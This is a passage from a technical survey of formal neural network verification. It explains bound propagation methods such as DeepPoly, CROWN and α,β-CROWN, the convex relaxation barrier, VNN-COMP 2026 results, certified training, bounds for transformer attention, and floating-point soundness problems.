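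ERAN can also use such a solver to give complete answers on small networks. For the first four ACAS Xu properties, this took 1 to 16 seconds on average across the 45 networks. When ERAN fails to prove robustness, it searches for a counterexample. The newest method in its documentation dates from 2022.

Researchers in optimisation and machine learning developed closely related bounds at about the time DeepPoly appeared. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN to find a guaranteed lower limit on the smallest change that makes a network mislabel an input. Like DeepPoly, CROWN puts one line above and one below each activation function and carries the bounds back to the input.

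An earlier method, Fast-Lin, required the two lines to be parallel, as DeepZ does. CROWN dropped this requirement and guaranteed distances up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's. It took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

### What bounds on single neurons lose

DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN all enclose the input and output of one ReLU at a time. The tightest convex shape for a single ReLU is the triangle. A linear programming solver can keep all the triangles without multiplying out their inequalities, so it might seem that, given enough time, it would remove most of the remaining error.

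The 12-variable network shows why it doesn't. At the input (1, 0), x₃ and x₄ are both 1. Each triangle allows an output of up to 1.5 there, so a solver still finds that x₇ could be 3. But x₅ and x₆ are actually both 1 at that input, and their sum never exceeds 2 anywhere in the square. The triangles don't restrict which pairs of outputs can occur together.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured the effect on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that any method of this kind could reach, but these bounds guaranteed only slightly larger distances than an existing fast method. The smallest changes that an attack needed to fool the networks were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the guaranteed distances.

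A weak attack could explain part of that gap. But Salman and colleagues also compared the share of images each method could prove robust against exact results from an integer programming solver, and even the best possible bounds didn't narrow the gap much. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

### Bounding neurons together

One way past the barrier is to bound several neurons jointly. In the 12-variable network, every input satisfies

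x₅ + x₆ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 1,

although this doesn't follow from the two triangles. Back-substitution turns it into x₇ ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, which is the true maximum. The ETH group's kPoly computes such inequalities for groups of up to k unstable neurons, and its successor PRIMA does so for many overlapping groups.

Joint bounds help, but their precision depends on how the network was trained. The SRI Lab tested PRIMA on the first 1,000 MNIST test images. On an ordinarily trained network with layers of 100 neurons, PRIMA proved 510 images robust at a distance of 0.026, out of at most 842 that could be proved. It took 159 seconds per image on average. On a convolutional network trained with DiffAI, it proved 775 out of at most 804 at a distance of 0.3, in 15 seconds each.

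Computing joint bounds for every neuron takes a long time, so Shmuel and Katz compute them only for a few neurons whose separate bounds look especially loose (*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, 2026). They added this method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on fully connected MNIST networks. The modified verifier solved 49% more problems than the basic version, with 17% less running time.

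Some of the lost information concerns a single neuron's inputs. The larger of two numbers in [0, 1] is

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

There is only one unstable ReLU, so kPoly has nothing to group it with. The triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5. But the ReLU's output is also at most 1 − x₂, and adding x₂ to that gives the correct bound of 1. The triangle lacks this inequality because it uses only the difference x₁ − x₂. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a method that uses a neuron's inputs separately and gets past the barrier without grouping neurons.

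The shape of the input set also affects how tight the bounds are. If an attacker's change is limited in Euclidean distance, the input set is a ball. Standard bound propagation effectively puts a box around a ball at each ReLU layer. According to *SDP-CROWN* (2025), treating the neurons jointly can tighten the bounds for a ball centred on zero by a factor of at most √n, where n is the number of neurons, which is 28 for n = 784.

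Researchers are still designing new domains. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) cites two by Duong, Le and Nguyen: CLAD, a "constrained abstract domain", and ZonoGPT, a step towards verifying large GPT models.

### Tuning the slopes and splitting the cases

For each neuron, DeepPoly chooses the lower-bound slope λ = 0 or λ = 1, whichever gives the relaxation a smaller area, but any slope from 0 to 1 is sound. The best slope depends on how later layers use the neuron's output. Suppose x lies in [−2, 2] and a later layer computes max(0, x) − 0.5x, which is never negative. Both of DeepPoly's choices give a lower bound of −1, while a slope of 0.5 gives the exact bound of 0.

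The verifier α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable parameters and searches for values that tighten the final bound. Every setting is sound, so it can stop the search at any time. Better slopes can recover the precision DeepPoly loses by dropping one side of the triangle. But if the neurons' intervals stay fixed, better slopes can't give a tighter bound than the full triangles do, and in the 12-variable network x₇ would keep its upper bound of 3.

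Branch and bound, the method behind complete verifiers, can remove the error completely. A common way to split a problem into cases is to pick an unstable neuron and treat negative and positive inputs separately, which makes its ReLU exact in both cases. For x₇, three cases are enough:

- If x₃ ≤ 0, then x₅ = 0 and x₆ ≤ 2, so x₇ ≤ 2.
- If x₃ ≥ 0 and x₄ ≤ 0, then x₇ = x₃ ≤ 2.
- If x₃ ≥ 0 and x₄ ≥ 0, then x₇ = x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

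The number of cases can still grow exponentially, so good bounds matter here too, because a verifier doesn't have to split a case further once the bounds settle it. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the success of the best current verifiers to branch and bound with fast bounding methods. Its own method uses linear constraints to speed up this process and is part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that grew out of CROWN.

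Verifiers can also add *cutting planes*, extra linear inequalities that remove impossible combinations of values. An earlier method took them from general integer programming solvers, which are too slow for large networks. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) instead derive them from the structure of the verification problem.

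### A barrier for every convex shape

Joint bounds get past the limit that Salman and colleagues found, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2026) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even the tightest possible joint bounds on whole layers are incomplete.

Their example starts with a layer that maps a square of inputs to a set of pairs (u₁, u₂). This set consists of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two line segments that continue along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes

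|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|,

which is at least 1 everywhere on the set. But any convex shape that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains the point halfway between them, (1, 1), where the result is 0. No convex shape around the first layer's outputs can therefore prove a lower bound above 0. Scaling up the last layer's weights makes the error as large as one likes.

Bounding several layers together doesn't solve the problem in general. Mao and colleagues show that the method can fail for any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them. They construct networks on which it fails by adding layers that pass their inputs on unchanged. They also prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version for which joint bounds on single layers are exact. This isn't yet a practical method, because constructing the equivalent version uses the exact output bounds that a verifier is trying to find.

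Splitting is more promising. Mao and colleagues prove that branch and bound never needs more cases with the tightest joint bounds than with single-neuron bounds, if both searches continue until the bounds are certain to be exact. In one constructed example, the joint bounds require exponentially fewer cases than DeepPoly's. On trained networks the gain could be much smaller, since the tightest joint bounds take far longer to compute for each case.

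## Which networks can be verified, and whether the proof holds on real hardware

Since 2020, an annual competition called VNN-COMP has run verifiers on the same problems, using rented computers of equal cost. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the regular track in July 2026 had 3,373 instances from 24 benchmarks. Each instance is a network, a property and a time limit. Thirteen tools took part.

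A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. The organisers rescale each benchmark so that the best tool on it gets 100 points. Without rescaling, safeNLP, a benchmark with 1,080 instances on sentence classifiers of about 4,000 parameters, would supply almost a third of the points.

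| Place | Tool | Score (out of 2,400) | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances. It had also come first in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

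Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, a verifier new in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines zonotopes, linear bounds with adjustable slopes, integer programming, and branch and bound on a graphics processor (GPU). Their group's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh.

PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, is the closest of the top three to AI2 and DeepZ. It runs abstract interpretation with several kinds of zonotope and adds branch and bound when one pass is not enough.

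SuperSimple does no splitting, so its results give an idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN's linear bounds, then α-CROWN's, and returns "unknown" if those fail. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties.

But the comparison exaggerates the effect of splitting. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU, and the organisers count it as taking part in 17 benchmarks, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN. The designers of three image benchmarks, with 600 instances in total, also removed properties that CROWN-style bounds could easily prove.

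### Why size alone does not set the difficulty

The networks in the competition vary enormously in size:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
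| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |

VGGNet16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, but in some of the properties verified for it, only one pixel can change. Neurons that don't depend on that pixel keep a fixed value, and many of the others stay on one side of zero, so the verifier has little to approximate.

The number of inputs also affects how well splitting works. Cutting each input range into ten parts gives 100 boxes for a lattice network with two inputs, but would give 10³⁰⁷² boxes for an image with 3,072 values.

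Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in difficulty. Suppose a neuron's input x ranges over [1, 3]. Its ReLU returns x and needs no approximation. The expression

2 + max(0, x − 2) − max(0, 2 − x)

also equals x, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. The Relusplitter benchmark uses this idea. Its program rewrites existing networks so that they have more unstable neurons and the same outputs.

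Parameter count does matter for memory. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, standard implementations of bound propagation must fit the weights and the coefficients of the bounds on one GPU. The paper adapts two methods used to train large models so that this data can be divided among several GPUs.

### Training a network so that it is easier to verify

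DiffAI, which produced several of the networks in DeepZ's tests, is an early method of *certified training*. The training program computes bounds over a whole set of inputs and adjusts the weights to improve those bounds.

The simplest version uses boxes: for each training image, an interval analysis bounds every label's score over all images within a distance ε. The program then computes the training loss from the worst case, which combines the correct label's lower bound with the upper bounds of all the others. If the correct label's score lies in [2, 5] and another label's lies in [1, 3], the worst case is 2 against 3, so the loss is high even if the network classifies the original image correctly by a wide margin.

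Training lowers this loss partly by narrowing the intervals. The output of an affine neuron with weights wᵢ and input ranges [lᵢ, uᵢ] has an interval of width

Σ|wᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ),

so the loss favours weights with small absolute values. Narrower intervals also leave fewer neurons unstable. The cost is accuracy, because the same pressure limits how closely the network can fit its data. MTL-IBP, a newer method, reduces this cost by mixing the box loss with an ordinary loss on adversarial examples.

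Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP for the 2026 competition. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a stated distance.

| Dataset and distance | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
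|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

Training a network to withstand pixel changes of up to 8/255, or eight brightness steps, lowers its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 57%, and the verifier can prove robustness for only about a third of the images.

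At 2/255, the wide network has higher standard accuracy but lower certified accuracy than the normal network. It may still be more robust, because α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14% of the images it tested on the wide network. If the network is robust on all of those, its robust accuracy is 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the normal network. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out. Kaulen concludes that verification time is becoming a major bottleneck for certified training.

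Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that, for any continuous function on a box and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and can be analyzed precisely with intervals. For every smaller box of inputs inside the original, interval analysis of the network gives the function's true range to within the tolerance. However, according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), the construction is likely to need exponentially large networks.

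In 2021 the same three researchers proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness requirement on those points that interval analysis cannot prove. The two theorems are compatible because the first permits a small error and a different network for each function.

### Bounding attention

Vision transformers are difficult to verify, even the small ones used in the competition. The benchmark's designers gave them only two or three layers, changed the type of normalisation, and let each pixel change by at most 1/255. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) identifies self-attention as the hardest part to verify.

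A self-attention layer computes three vectors, called the query, key and value, for each word or image patch. It scores a pair of items by multiplying one item's query by the other's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer returns the weighted average of the values.

In an affine layer, each product has a fixed weight as one of its factors. In attention, both factors depend on the input. For x in [l₁, u₁] and y in [l₂, u₂], the 2020 paper uses the bounds

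l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂ ≤ xy ≤ u₂x + l₁y − l₁u₂.

Expanding (x − l₁)(y − l₂) ≥ 0 gives the lower bound on xy, and expanding (x − l₁)(u₂ − y) ≥ 0 gives the upper bound. If both variables range over [−1, 1], the bounds at x = y = 0 are −1 and 1, although the true product is 0. The bounds on a score that adds up 64 such products could be off by 64 in either direction. Halving both ranges cuts the largest error to a quarter, so the bounds are much tighter for very small changes to the input.

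Softmax then applies exponentials and a division. With two scores a and b, the first weight is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). If the verifier tracks only the range [−1, 1] for each score, it can bound this weight only between 0.12 and 0.88, even if a and b are always equal and the weight is therefore exactly 0.5. Separate intervals for the two weights also allow them to add up to 1.76, although the true sum is always 1. The layer then multiplies the weights by the values, which carries these errors into another product.

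*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduces DeepT, which extends zonotopes to dot products and softmax. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues) proposes linear bounds with adjustable parameters for dot products, much as α-CROWN does for ReLU.

Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) consider ordinary zonotopes not expressive enough for softmax. In *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, they use a version with added linear constraints and on/off variables, which can represent non-convex sets. Finding a variable's range in such a set previously meant solving an integer program, which takes exponential time. They use Lagrangian duality to make this calculation practical for larger models.

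For language models, most results still cover small models or single components. The safeNLP benchmark involves verifying a two-layer classifier whose inputs come from a language model, but not the language model itself. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) certifies individual attention heads of GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. ZonoGPT, from September 2026, is meant for larger models.

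*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses all of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 transformer blocks. Its zonotope method checks whether the most likely next token stays the same when the vectors that represent the input change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 samples.

These certificates are not proofs, however. The method relies on a safety multiplier, and with a multiplier of 1.5 it certified some cases wrongly. Raising the multiplier to 2 removed the errors in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a much smaller model, but this does not guarantee correct results in other cases, and it lowered the certified share from 54% to 40%.

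Experts still design most abstract transformers and prove their soundness by hand. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), Gu, Singh and Singh investigate whether large language models can produce provably sound ones.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which has limited precision. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds contain the exact real-number output, from practical soundness, where they contain every output that the deployed program can return.

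The difference arises because the result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of the additions. Above 2⁵³, the common 64-bit format can represent only even whole numbers. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

Each layer of a network adds up many products, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the program processes at once. On a GPU, which adds many numbers in parallel, the order can change from one run to the next.

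Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up. An interval analysis that adds the three numbers in the first order gets [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] and then [0, 2], which contains both possible results. In the second order, no step needs rounding, so the analysis gets [1, 1], which contains the exact answer but not the 0 that a computer using the first order would return.

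Szász and colleagues proved that for any deployment that uses standard floating-point numbers and may add in any order, some sum and order of analysis will make the interval miss a possible output. The theorem also applies to DeepPoly, CROWN and DeepZ, because they reduce to a form of interval arithmetic on a sum of constants. The researchers also tested eight verifiers on networks built to expose differences between analysis and deployment, and all eight, including DeepPoly and DeepZ, failed in some setting. The tests don't show how often the problem affects ordinary networks.

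A verifier could in principle search for the orders that give the smallest and largest results. But sorting the numbers from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, does not always find the smallest result. Szász and colleagues suspect that the search is NP-hard.

Rounding also makes some counterexamples ambiguous. In earlier years, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could be marked correct for proving a property and another for disproving it. In 2026 the organisers ran every submitted counterexample in one fixed version of their reference software. If the input met the conditions for a counterexample exactly but the output missed them by up to 10⁻⁴, the tool still got its points, but tools that had proved the property were not penalised. The organisers call this rule a compromise, since the reference software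 also rounds.

### Making proofs hold for the deployed program

The most direct solution is to make the deployed program always add in the same order, with the same precision and rounding. Szász and colleagues also proved that an interval analysis that follows this order is then practically sound. But the developer has to give up any optimisation that changes the order, and repeat the proof after moving the network to hardware that computes differently.

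Fixed-point arithmetic stores each number as a whole multiple of a fixed unit, such as 1/256. Adding these numbers is exact as long as the sum fits in the available bits, so every order of addition gives the same result. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error has a known limit that a verifier can include in its bounds. Converting a trained network to this format changes its weights slightly, and *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses zonotopes to analyse the resulting error.

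The verifier itself can also have a bug. Eight of the thirteen tools in VNN-COMP 2026 had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect, although the count includes missing counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one, while Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. Agate had 955, and its developer blamed a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A false proof is harder to detect, because the property may be false even if no other tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks address this with properties that their designers already know to be true or false. SAT ReLU encodes logic formulas as networks, and some SoundnessBench properties have counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find.

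Such tests can reveal bugs in a verifier but cannot rule them out. A stronger check is to have the verifier output a proof that a much simpler program can examine. With branch and bound, the proof can list all the cases and show how the linear constraints in each one lead to a contradiction. Suppose one case has the constraints y ≤ 0.5x + 1 and x ≤ 2, and a violation would need y ≥ 3. Adding half of the second inequality to the first gives y ≤ 2, so no violation is possible in that case. The checker only has to repeat this arithmetic for each case and confirm that the cases cover the whole input set.

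The organisers' long-term goal is to require such proofs from every tool. These proofs would protect users from bugs in the verifier, but not from differences between the verified network and the deployed one. If a proof assumes exact arithmetic, the checker can correctly accept it even though the deployed network breaks the property.
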